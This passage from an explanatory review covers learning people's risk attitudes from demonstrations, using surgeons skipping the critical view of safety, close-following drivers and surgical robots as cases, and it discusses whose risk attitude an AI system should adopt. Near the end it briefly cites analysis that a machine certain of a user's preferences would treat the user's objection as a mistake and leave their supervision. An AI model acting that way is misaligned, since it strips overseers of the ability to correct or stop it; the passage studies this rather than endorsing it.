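- The lower third of the gallbladder is free of the liver.
- Two structures, and only two, enter the gallbladder.

Reviewers often give up to 2 points for each condition and accept a total of 5 or 6.

Results vary across four video studies. *AI-based computer vision as an adjunct tool for CVS documentation* (Dayan, Ortenzi and Nizri, 2026) studied a hospital in Tel Aviv. *Critical view of safety in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used videos from a surgical competition in Sichuan, China. *Assessment of Safety and Errors in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Alvarez Tiburcio, Gonzalez Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed operations by 11 teams in Veracruz, Mexico. The smallest study, *How often do surgeons obtain the critical view of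 safety* (Oommen, Anderson-Montoya and colleagues), recorded ten surgeons once each.

| Operations | View reached, according to reviewers | View reached, according to surgeons' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Tel Aviv (279) | 74.2% | 92.5% |
| Veracruz (106) | 54.7% | – |
| Ten surgeons (10) | 20% | 40% |
| Sichuan, little inflammation (99) | 18.2% | – |
| Sichuan, inflamed (61) | 9.8% | – |

The rows aren't a fair comparison of surgeons, because the scoring and the selection of videos differed. The Sichuan surgeons entered operations they considered good, so their everyday rate may be even lower. The Tel Aviv hospital had already run a programme to improve its rate.

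In Tel Aviv, three experts watched every video and judged by majority that 72 operations had not achieved the critical view of safety. In their reports, the surgeons said they had achieved the view in 59 of these operations, said they had not in 7, and didn't mention it in 6. Dayan and colleagues suggest that surgeons misremember, fill in templates that presume success, or worry about lawsuits. A learner trained on labels from these reports would miss nearly every skipped checkpoint. *Patient and surgeon predictors of achieving the critical view of safety* relied on operative notes, and acknowledges that the higher rates it found among some groups of surgeons may reflect how they write up operations.

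Software that analyzes the video is an alternative. The program in use at Tel Aviv caught 62 of the 72 failures, but it also flagged 63 of the 207 operations that the experts had passed, so only about half of its reports of a missed view were correct.

Human raters also disagree with each other. The three Tel Aviv experts were unanimous on three-quarters of the operations. Grüter and colleagues had a surgeon and a surgical trainee score each of 283 videos, and in 29% of them one thought the view adequate and the other didn't. If both were wrong equally often and independently of each other, each would have misjudged about 18% of the videos. Although the written rule is clear, a learner that uses it to detect skipped safety steps would start with many wrong labels.

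### Why surgeons miss the view

Many surgeons seem not to know what the checkpoint requires. Of the 105 surgeons who answered Jin and colleagues' questionnaire, 81% understood the basic idea, but only five identified all three conditions without error. *Lacunar implementation of the Critical View of Safety technique for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (van de Graaf, van den Bos and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar gap in the Netherlands, where 98.2% of surgeons said they used the technique but 16.9% correctly picked out its conditions. A surgeon who wrongly believes they have reached the view has made a mistake rather than knowingly skipped a safety step.

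Jin and colleagues also compared surgeons' questionnaire answers with videos of their operations. Surgeons who misunderstood the second or third condition had more than eight times the odds of other surgeons of getting a low score rather than an adequate one. So did surgeons who usually worked in an unconventional order. The questionnaire also asked how far surgeons put efficiency before delicacy at each stage, but this preference did not appear in the final statistical model. This is some evidence against haste as the main cause, but it isn't strong, because only 24 operations reached the view and the estimates are very imprecise. For the second condition, plausible odds ratios range from 1.6 to 49.

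Surgeons may also miss the view because the operation is too difficult. In Veracruz, scores for the view fell as inflammation and scarring got worse. Alvarez Tiburcio and colleagues identified 705 errors in 3,180 steps, nearly all of them procedural, especially repeated or extra steps. These became more common in difficult cases, and the researchers suggest that surgeons may have been adapting to what they found. They also warn that insisting on the view in a badly inflamed patient can raise the risk of injury. Removing only part of the gallbladder, or switching to open surgery, may then be safer. A missed view can therefore accompany a cautious decision. The Veracruz analysis left out operations that ended in open surgery, so its videos exclude some of the most cautious decisions.

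Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, since more than four-fifths of the less inflamed operations in Sichuan missed the view as well.

Experience does not reliably correct the habit of cutting without an adequate view, either. At an injury rate of 0.5%, a surgeon has about a 61% chance of performing 100 operations without injuring a bile duct. Oommen and colleagues recorded ten surgeons, eight of whom cut without an adequate view, and none of the patients had a significant complication.

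Suppose an IRL learner assumes that a surgeon who skips the view has judged the risk correctly. In an invented example, reaching the view takes ten more minutes and lowers the risk of injury by 0.4 percentage points. A risk-neutral surgeon who skips it must then regard an injury as less bad than 10 / 0.004 = 2,500 minutes of extra operating, or about 42 hours, which would be a shocking attitude. But if the surgeon wrongly thinks the anatomy is already clear, and puts the extra risk at one in 100,000, the limit rises to a million minutes, or nearly two years. The video would be the same in both cases, but the surveys make the second explanation much more plausible.

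Some surgeons probably do cut corners. Dayan and colleagues report that the Tel Aviv programme, which used the same video software, raised the share of operations reaching the view from 39.2% to 69.2% within three months, so many of the earlier failures were avoidable. Surgeons may have learned what the view requires, or they may have already known and stopped skipping steps to save time once someone was checking.

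### Tired surgeons

Fatigue could make surgeons miss steps without changing what they want. Bereuter, Fries and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of acute sleep deprivation on laparoscopic performance*, tested 20 surgeons on three bench tasks, once when rested and once in the middle of a night shift, in random order. On the night shift, the surgeons had typically been awake for 17 hours.

The tired surgeons made no more errors, but they worked more slowly. Moving pegs took a median of 192 seconds instead of 142, and cutting out a circle took 168 instead of 144. They may have slowed down deliberately to stay accurate, or tiredness may have slowed their hands. A learner that assumed fixed abilities would attribute the slower movements to greater caution. It would make the opposite mistake with a tired driver who follows too closely. The trial had only 20 surgeons, so it could have missed a modest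 rise in errors. Participants who felt very tired tended to press harder on the practice material, which might matter in a patient.

A wider overview, *A well-rested scalpel*, reports that sleep loss lowers technical performance in simulators by 11–32%, but only about a third of clinical studies find more complications among tired surgeons' patients. It also reports that decision-making gets worse even when simple working memory is unaffected. Bench tests of dexterity may therefore miss the kind of fatigue most likely to make someone skip a checkpoint.

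### Surgeons' appetite for risk

In *Risk taking propensity*, Mackay, Clark and colleagues (2022) gave 20 bowel surgeons, 30 nurses and 100 patients in Brisbane a questionnaire about everyday risk-taking. On a scale from 12 to 60, the surgeons averaged 26.8, the nurses 23.0 and the patients 20.0.

A temporary stoma is an opening that diverts waste into a bag while a join in the bowel heals. It protects against the harm of a leak but is unpleasant and requires another operation to reverse. The researchers then asked participants how high the risk of a leak would have to be before every patient should have one. Surgeons had the greatest appetite for risk in their own lives but wanted the most protection for patients, with an average answer of 15%, compared with 25% for patients and 28% for nurses.

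This needn't mean that surgeons become risk-averse at work. If we assume a stoma removes all the harm of a leak, a risk-neutral person with a threshold of 15% considers a leak about 6.7 times as bad as a stoma (1 / 0.15). A threshold of 25% implies four times as bad. Surgeons have seen leaks and have to deal with them, so they may just consider leaks worse. Mackay and colleagues also suggest that surgeons feel personally responsible.

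The surgeons answered differently when they imagined being the patient. With a leak risk of 5%, 60% of them would gamble some of their remaining life expectancy to avoid a temporary stoma, compared with 13% of the patients, though the surgeons would gamble only a small part of it. A learner shouldn't assume that a surgeon has the same attitude to risk for themselves as for their patients. Surgeons' personal attitudes may still matter, since Mackay and colleagues cite earlier work in which more risk-averse surgeons were more likely to choose a stoma.

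### What surgical robots learn from demonstrations

No published study appears to have used IRL to infer a surgeon's attitude to risk. Singh and colleagues tested their risk-sensitive method on driving, and *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* used a grid world and a model of a ride-sharing passenger. Researchers who use surgical demonstrations have mostly wanted to train a robot to do the task.

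*Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery* (Karimi, Ho and colleagues, 2024) is the closest work to IRL on flawed demonstrations. Electrocautery means cutting tissue with electrically generated heat. The researchers used T-REX to learn a reward from ranked demonstrations, then trained a policy on it by trial and error in simulation. In one task the robot had to reach two spheres, and in the other it had to find where a flap of tissue was attached.

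The policy succeeded about 80% of the time on both tasks. It improved on behavioural cloning by 64.13% on the first and 44.70% on the second, although both methods used the same number of expert demonstrations, so better examples alone can't explain the gain. Practice probably explains much of it, because a policy trained by trial and error makes mistakes in training and learns to recover from them, while a cloned policy can drift into situations that no expert recorded.

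Karimi and colleagues then tried the policy on pieces of beef muscle, and it succeeded in five of seven trials. In the other two, the tool stopped just short, apparently because real tissue looked different from simulated tissue. The learned policy guided the tool only as far as the attachment point, where a pre-programmed side-to-side motion cut the tissue.

No surgeon produced the flawed demonstrations. A motion planner generated them by sending the tool to a random mixture of attachment points and irrelevant places. The researchers then ranked them with a reward they had written themselves,

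1 / (d² + ε)

where d is the distance to the nearest remaining attachment point and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. This let them check the learned reward against a known answer, but it made the problem much easier than learning from people. The planner's errors were aimless, whereas a hurried surgeon's would all lean towards saving time. The reward also contains no penalty for burning healthy tissue, so the rankings couldn't teach the robot how much danger to accept. Karimi and colleagues leave for later work how well non-experts would rank demonstrations and how much ranking errors would matter.

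More recent systems imitate people directly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, recorded 160 demonstrations of an assistant's job, which is to grab the thread after each stitch, pull it and let go. They compared four kinds of policy while varying the number of demonstrations, the camera's position and the background. π0, which starts from a model already trained on images and text, performed best. They did not test the effect of careless demonstrators.

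*SurgVIL* (2026) combines open-source videos of surgery with 1,000 recordings of picking up a needle from a practice pad and 700 of cutting on a model gallbladder. For the needle task, the researchers selected 500 video episodes of a da Vinci robot picking up a needle. Selecting by task keeps out irrelevant footage, but it wouldn't by itself remove a surgeon's bad habits. In the gallbladder task, the surgical clips are already on the duct or artery when the robot begins to cut. Someone has already decided that this is the right structure to cut, so the robot can't learn from these demonstrations when to stop and check.

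*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* comes much closer to a complete operation. Its researchers attached sensors to hand-held instruments and trained a policy on 849 demonstrations recorded in living subjects. The robot then removed the appendix in three of four live rabbits, sharing control with a surgeon. The software meant to recognise each stage failed with the camera used on the day, so the surgeon decided when to move on to the next one. In a gallbladder operation, a surgeon making that decision either waits for the critical view or goes ahead without it.

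## Gathering better evidence and acting on remaining doubt

More driving logs and surgical videos of the same kind won't show what people believed about the danger. Researchers can learn more if they choose which situations to record, measure how long people take to decide, or ask them questions.

### Close calls

Easy decisions reveal almost nothing about how someone weighs risks. Laidlaw and Russell, in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, give the example of deciding whether to quarantine a traveller. If an infallible test comes back negative, nobody would order a quarantine, so the decision can't show how an official weighs freedom against public health. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, officials may disagree, and their decisions reveal their priorities.

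In the set-up that Laidlaw and Russell study, a person repeatedly chooses between two actions, and the better one depends on a fact the person doesn't yet know. For the driver, that fact is whether following closely would end in a crash on this trip. Let q be the probability of a crash, given everything the driver can see. Laidlaw and Russell show that one number captures how the person trades off the two possible mistakes:

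c = cost of needless caution / (cost of needless caution + cost of a missed danger)

Hanging back when there would have been no crash gives the driver 1 instead of 2, a cost of 1. Following closely into a crash gives −60 instead of 1, a cost of 61. So c is 1/62, or about 1.6%, and the best rule is to hang back whenever q is at least that high. The learner only has to find the risk at which the driver switches. To get within ε of it with probability 1 − δ, it needs at most

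ln(2/δ) / (p × ε)

decisions, where p measures how densely the situations cluster around the switching point. No method can manage with substantially fewer.

Suppose the crash risks on a driver's trips range evenly from 0 to 4%, so that p is 1/0.04 = 25. About 74 decisions are then enough to find the switching point to within 0.2 percentage points with 95% confidence. An error of that size would put the estimated crash cost between 53 and 69, when the true cost is 60. The learner would need about 740 decisions if nine trips in ten carried no risk, and no number would be enough if every decision were obvious.

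The method also works for some people who choose badly. Laidlaw and Russell consider someone who ignores part of the available information but makes the best use of the rest, such as a busy emergency doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. A driver might similarly notice the traffic but not the road surface, even though roads are wet half the time.

| Traffic | Crash risk, dry | Crash risk, wet | Average | Driver's choice, wet or dry |
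|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.5% | 2% | 1.25% | Follows closely |
| Heavy | 1% | 3% | 2% | Hangs back |

This driver accepts a 2% risk on a wet road in light traffic and refuses a 1% risk on a dry road in heavy traffic. A learner that assumes the driver uses all the information can't explain both choices with any single crash cost, and a Boltzmann learner would attribute them partly to noise. A learner that models the blind spot can calculate the risk the driver perceives. The switching point then lies between 1.25% and 2%, so the crash cost is between 48 and 78.

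One condition is that a change in c must move the person's decisions in only one direction. For example, a driver who starts to care more about avoiding crashes can't begin following closely in situations where they used to hang back. Anyone who makes the best use of a fixed part of the available information meets this condition.

If the learner doesn't know what the driver ignores, it can try several possibilities. This driver's blind spot is easy to find, because the driver behaves the same on wet and dry roads. In general, though, when the blind spot is unknown, halving the error takes about four times as many decisions instead of twice as many, and the guarantee needs a further condition. Roughly, if a driver with a different blind spot could imitate this one almost perfectly, that must still be true when this driver's preferences change slightly. Laidlaw and Russell give a case where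 the condition fails and the learner can't identify the preferences.

This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the theorem strongly limits how the person can go wrong. If the learner knows only that someone comes close to the best possible result, even unlimited data leave c uncertain. The theorem also assumes that the learner and the person both know the true probabilities. A driver who thinks every risk is half its real size will switch at 3.2% instead of 1.6%, and the learner will infer a crash cost of 29. Close calls therefore help a good deal with inattention but don't reveal a false belief about the odds.

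### Choosing the next situation

A learner that can influence the situation doesn't have to wait for close calls. In the method of Singh and colleagues, each choice can rule out some of the probability distributions that a driver might be using, but many choices rule out only distributions that earlier choices had already excluded. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner control the car in front. Before each manoeuvre, the learner predicts which distributions the driver's response might rule out, and favours manoeuvres that would cut into the remaining set from a new direction. In simulations with six randomly generated tasks and demonstrators, this method found the demonstrator's risk attitude faster, and with less variation between runs, than choosing manoeuvres at random.

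The test with people was much weaker. Participants in a driving simulator followed a car that, every four seconds, kept its speed, accelerated or braked. They knew the three options but not how likely each was. Chen and colleagues did not run the active method live, because people tend to change their driving style from one session to the next. The researchers checked afterwards whether the method would have favoured the manoeuvres that turned out to be informative. For one participant, whom they call risk-seeking, the most informative manoeuvre was the lead car accelerating. The active method would have picked it 42% of the time, but the experiment already used it about 40% of the time.

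That participant kept up a high speed for about four seconds while the gap closed quickly. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the participant thought the leader was unlikely to brake, which needn't involve any liking for risk. Active learning narrows the set faster, but the set still doesn't separate a participant's caution from their beliefs.

Letting the learner choose the manoeuvres also creates a danger. If the leader brakes more often to test a driver, the driver learns to expect frequent braking. The method assumes that the driver's view of the odds stays fixed, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people adapt.

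### Asking for comparisons

When a demonstrator is very erratic, it can be better to stop collecting demonstrations and ask them to compare recordings instead. Suppose there are ten ways to drive a stretch of road, and only two of them would show how much the driver minds a crash. A driver who chooses almost at random will pick one of the other eight about 80% of the time. A learner that asks which of two recordings is better can show the driver exactly those two.

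*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports that in simulated navigation tasks, the best available comparison was more informative than the best available demonstration when β was low, even though the simulated person was equally noisy in both. Demonstrations were more informative when β was high, because when a precise person picks one route out of many, that choice rules out a lot of rewards at once.

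In practice, β may also differ between demonstrations and comparisons, since judging a manoeuvre is often easier than performing it. The researchers recommend measuring β separately for each kind of evidence. They give people a known goal, measure how well those people pursue it, and use the result to interpret their behaviour when the goal is unknown. In a study of seven people who gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls, this calibration improved the inferred rewards. It helped most when the learner could choose between requesting a demonstration and requesting a comparison.

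Seven people is a very small sample. More fundamentally, calibration helped in the simulations with short-sighted demonstrators but not with optimistic ones, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. For optimists, the best-fitting β varied a lot from one reward to another, so a value measured on a known goal didn't carry over. Optimism is one of the most likely reasons for following too closely.

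### How long a choice takes

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) point out in *Time Will Tell* that choices alone don't show which of two options a person prefers unless we make an assumption about the noise. In their example, someone whose attitude to risk varies from moment to moment chooses between a certain 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. The person takes the certain 1 on 60% of occasions, but the gamble has the higher utility on average because they sometimes prefer it by a lot.

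Response times can help because people decide faster when one option seems much better than the other. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that a person prefers option A to option B, whatever the shape of the noise, if this holds for every time limit t:

share of choices that are A and take at most t ≥ share that are B and take at most t

Suppose a driver hangs back on 60 of 100 occasions and follows closely on the other 40. If 20 of the decisions to hang back took less than a second, compared with 10 of the decisions to follow closely, and hanging back also leads when decisions are counted up to every longer time limit, then the driver prefers to hang back. If 25 of the decisions made in under a second were to follow closely and only 10 were to hang back, the condition fails. The driver may have had a few strong urges to follow closely that outweigh a larger number of weak inclinations to hang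 back.

To measure how strong a preference is, researchers usually turn to the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person collects noisy impressions in favour of one option or the other and decides when the balance reaches a boundary. With the boundaries at ½ and −½, as in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), the difference in value between A and B is

½ × (share of A − share of B) / average time

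A learner that sees only choices can't distinguish between two drivers who both hang back 75% of the time. If one takes one second on average to decide and the other takes two, the differences in value between their options are 0.25 and 0.125, respectively. The quicker driver has the stronger preference and also the noisier impressions. Response-time data may already exist. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes that experiments often have time stamps even when they weren't designed to study response times.

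The best evidence on risk comes from Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*. They used two sets of data in which people chose between the same pairs of lotteries 12 or 20 times. Their method compares every lottery with one reference lottery. If someone picks A over the reference quickly and B over it slowly, then A is probably the better of the two in that person's eyes, even if the person has never compared A with B. (The exact rule also takes into account how often the person picked each one.)

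| | Response-time method | Best standard method |
|---|---|---|
| New choices predicted correctly, 60 people | 76% | 60% |
| New choices predicted correctly, 30 people | 72% | 59% |
| Average error in predicted choice frequency, 60 people | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Average error in predicted choice frequency, 30 people | 0.26 | 0.19 |

The standard methods, which fitted the CRRA and CARA curves described earlier, were clearly worse than the response-time method at predicting which lottery a person would pick. For predicting how often the person would pick it, the response-time method needed a stronger assumption about the noise and was no better than the best standard method, which differed between the two datasets. The response-time method also only ranks lotteries and doesn't measure the person's attitude to risk, so it can't predict what the person would do with lotteries it hasn't ranked.

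Response times would be harder to use on the road. A driver may respond late because they were looking in the mirror. A driver in a hurry may decide on less evidence, which makes them faster and more error-prone without changing what they want. A learner that assumed people always need the same amount of evidence to decide would mistake the haste for a strong preference.

### Testing the close-following driver

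Several simple tests would help distinguish the five explanations for why the driver follows closely at a 2% risk. The table assumes the error-prone driver has a β of 1 and the others choose without error.

| Explanation | 20 trips on the same road | More time to decide | Driver hears the true risk | Driver watches the recording next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Follows closely every time | No change | No change | Approves |
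| False belief | Follows closely every time | No change | Hangs back | Approves until told the risk |
| Systematic bias | Follows closely every time | No change | No change | Approves |
| Random error | Follows closely about 9 times | Hangs back more often | No change | Calls it a slip |
| Corner-cutting | Follows closely whenever late | No change | No change | Thinks they should have hung back |

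Repeating the same choice tests for random error, and is easy to do in a simulator. But *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that a person who has to choose between two options they can't compare may also pick differently each time, and so appear irrational. A driver, for example, may not know how to weigh saving ten minutes against a small chance of hurting someone. Letting people answer "I can't say" would help distinguish such cases from carelessness.

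Comparing a demonstrator's choices with and without time pressure tests whether the errors come from haste. One of the datasets that Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani used had trials with a four-second limit and trials with no limit, and their method beat the standard ones in both. For a driver, the comparison would have to change only the time available for the decision, because making the driver late for the whole trip would also lead them to cut corners.

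Telling people the true odds is the most direct test for a false belief, but many driving experiments, including those by Singh and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, kept the odds from their participants. An experimenter could tell half the participants the odds and compare the two groups. This test should come last, because participants can't unlearn the odds.

Having people watch recordings of their own behavior comes closest to testing what they endorse on reflection. Basu and colleagues did something similar with the passengers in their simulator. Each recording should ideally stop before the outcome, so that people judge their decision and not their luck.

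The driver with a systematic bias and the driver who minds a crash less give the same answers throughout the table. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to raise the risk, as on the wet road in the first section.

### Acting while several attitudes still fit

Even after such tests, a system will often have to act before it knows which explanation is right. It can assign a probability to each possible reward and check how much a plan would lose under each one. Suppose a learner has narrowed the crash cost to three values. The table shows the loss per trip on the 2% road, compared with the better action for that crash cost.

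| Crash cost | Probability | Loss from following closely | Loss from hanging back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 0 | 0.16 |
| 60 | 15% | 0.24 | 0 |
| 100 | 5% | 1.04 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Average over the worst 20% | | 0.44 | 0.16 |

A system that picks the most probable reward or minimises the average loss follows closely, whereas one that minimises the average loss over the worst 20% of cases stays farther back. This last rule is CVaR again, applied here to the learner's doubt about the driver rather than to the driver's feelings about crashes. If the driver really does weigh a crash at only 40, the cautious system gives up 0.16 on every trip.

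The system can also ask for help. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method that decides when and where to ask:

1. Draw many possible rewards, in proportion to how well they explain the demonstrations so far.
2. Find the best policy for the most probable reward.
3. For each starting situation, calculate how much that policy would lose under each of the other rewards.
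4. Take a high percentile of those losses, such as the 95th, as the risk in that situation.
5. Ask the person what to do where the risk is highest, and repeat until it is below a chosen limit everywhere.

In the driver's case, the 95th percentile of the loss from following closely on the 2% road is 0.24, so a system with a limit of 0.2 would ask. It wouldn't ask on a road with a risk of 0.5%, where following closely is better under all three crash costs, or on a road with a risk of 4%, where hanging back is better under all three. The uncertainty about the crash cost is the same on every road, but it only affects which choice is better near the switching point.

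However, a percentile can miss the worst cases. The 5% chance that the crash cost is 100 doesn't affect the 95th percentile, which would still be 0.24 if that cost were 1,000. An average over the worst cases would account for that cost. The method also checks only the policy for the most probable reward and doesn't look for a more cautious policy.

On small simulated grids, Brown and colleagues found that their questions reduced the loss faster than questions about situations where the learner was merely unsure which action the person would take. In an alternative version, the robot shows the person a stretch of its own behaviour and asks which parts were good or bad. In that test, an earlier method learned more from each question but took 866 seconds to choose one, compared with a hundredth of a second for theirs. As demonstrations accumulated in a simple motorway simulation, the questions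 shifted towards rare situations that the demonstrations hadn't covered.

The risk estimate depends on an accurate model of the person. Brown and colleagues use the Boltzmann model, so recordings of a driver who is always late would lead the learner to conclude with confidence that the driver places little weight on avoiding crashes. It would then calculate a small risk and stop asking for more evidence. Even if it did ask, it might get another hurried answer, so it would do better to ask when the driver has time to spare.

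A system that settles on a single reward has even less reason to ask. Benavoli and colleagues analyse a machine that can act at once, do nothing, or let a person approve or stop its plan. If the person is fully rational, the machine always does at least as well by letting them decide. If the person sometimes errs, the machine will stay under their supervision only if it explicitly models its own uncertainty about what they want. A machine that is certain the crash cost is 40 would treat the driver's objection as a mistake.

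### Whose attitude to risk

Even a system that knew a person's attitude to risk exactly would still have to decide whether to adopt it. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) set out three positions from the philosopher Johanna Thoma. Someone who acts for another person might have to defer to that person's attitude, might have to follow some outside standard, or might be free to use any reasonable attitude, including their own.

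Whether a system should defer to its user's attitude to risk depends largely on why that attitude matters. Suppose a cautious person learns that their financial adviser made a wild bet with their retirement savings and won. The client has lost nothing if caution is only a means of ending up with enough money, but if they also mind having their savings put at risk, the bet was bad for them even though it paid off. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that the means-to-an-end view leaves room for a system to use a better strategy than its user's, while the other view favours deference.

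They connect this to the system's role. An assistant that writes emails in someone's name represents that person and should take the risks that person would take, while a tool only has to produce good results. A self-driving car seems closer to a tool, since nobody judges the passenger by its following distance. Its maker could offer a few settings, much as investment firms offer a choice of portfolios. In one such menu, $10,000 invested in 1970 would have grown to about $390,000 by 2014 in a cautious portfolio, with a maximum loss of 14%, and to about $892,000 in an aggressive one, with a maximum loss of 44%.

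Deferring to users respects their right to run their own lives, but it has an obvious weakness when a user is reckless. Clatterbuck and colleagues say it would be unacceptable to match a self-driving car's attitude to risk to that of someone who drives 30 miles per hour over the limit and cuts across lanes. The maker also has its own reason to refuse, because it shares responsibility for what the car does. When a Google self-driving car hit a bus in 2016, Google accepted some of the blame.

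Clatterbuck and colleagues report the philosopher Lara Buchak's argument that anyone who decides for several people, or for someone whose risk attitude is unknown, should adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. Her argument applies to most systems that learn from risky demonstrations, since they rarely know the demonstrator's attitude. But someone who always picks the safe investment will probably retire with much less money, and on a road with a 1% crash risk, a driver who values a crash at −60 loses 0.38 per trip by hanging back. Somebody also has to decide which attitudes are reasonable, and people disagree about that even for risks as ordinary as following distance.

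The third candidate is the attitude a person would endorse on reflection. Clatterbuck and colleagues say that a car that copied a reckless owner would match the owner's stated preferences but probably not their deepest ones, which are likely to include staying unhurt. Reflection can also support conflicting attitudes. A client may be cautious about each investment and equally cautious about being poor in retirement, and an adviser can't fully satisfy both concerns.

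As with safety rules, the reflective attitude seems the best guide for risks that fall only on the user. While that attitude is unknown, Buchak's default is a sensible starting point, which the system should revise as evidence comes in. This resembles two of the designs that Clatterbuck and colleagues list, one with a default that adjusts partly to the user and one that defers to the user within fixed limits. The limits matter most on a public road. For the driver in the table of three crash costs, the car would leave a larger gap on the 2% road at first. It would follow more closely only if the driver still preferred that when unhurried and aware of the odds, and never closer than the safety of other road users allows.
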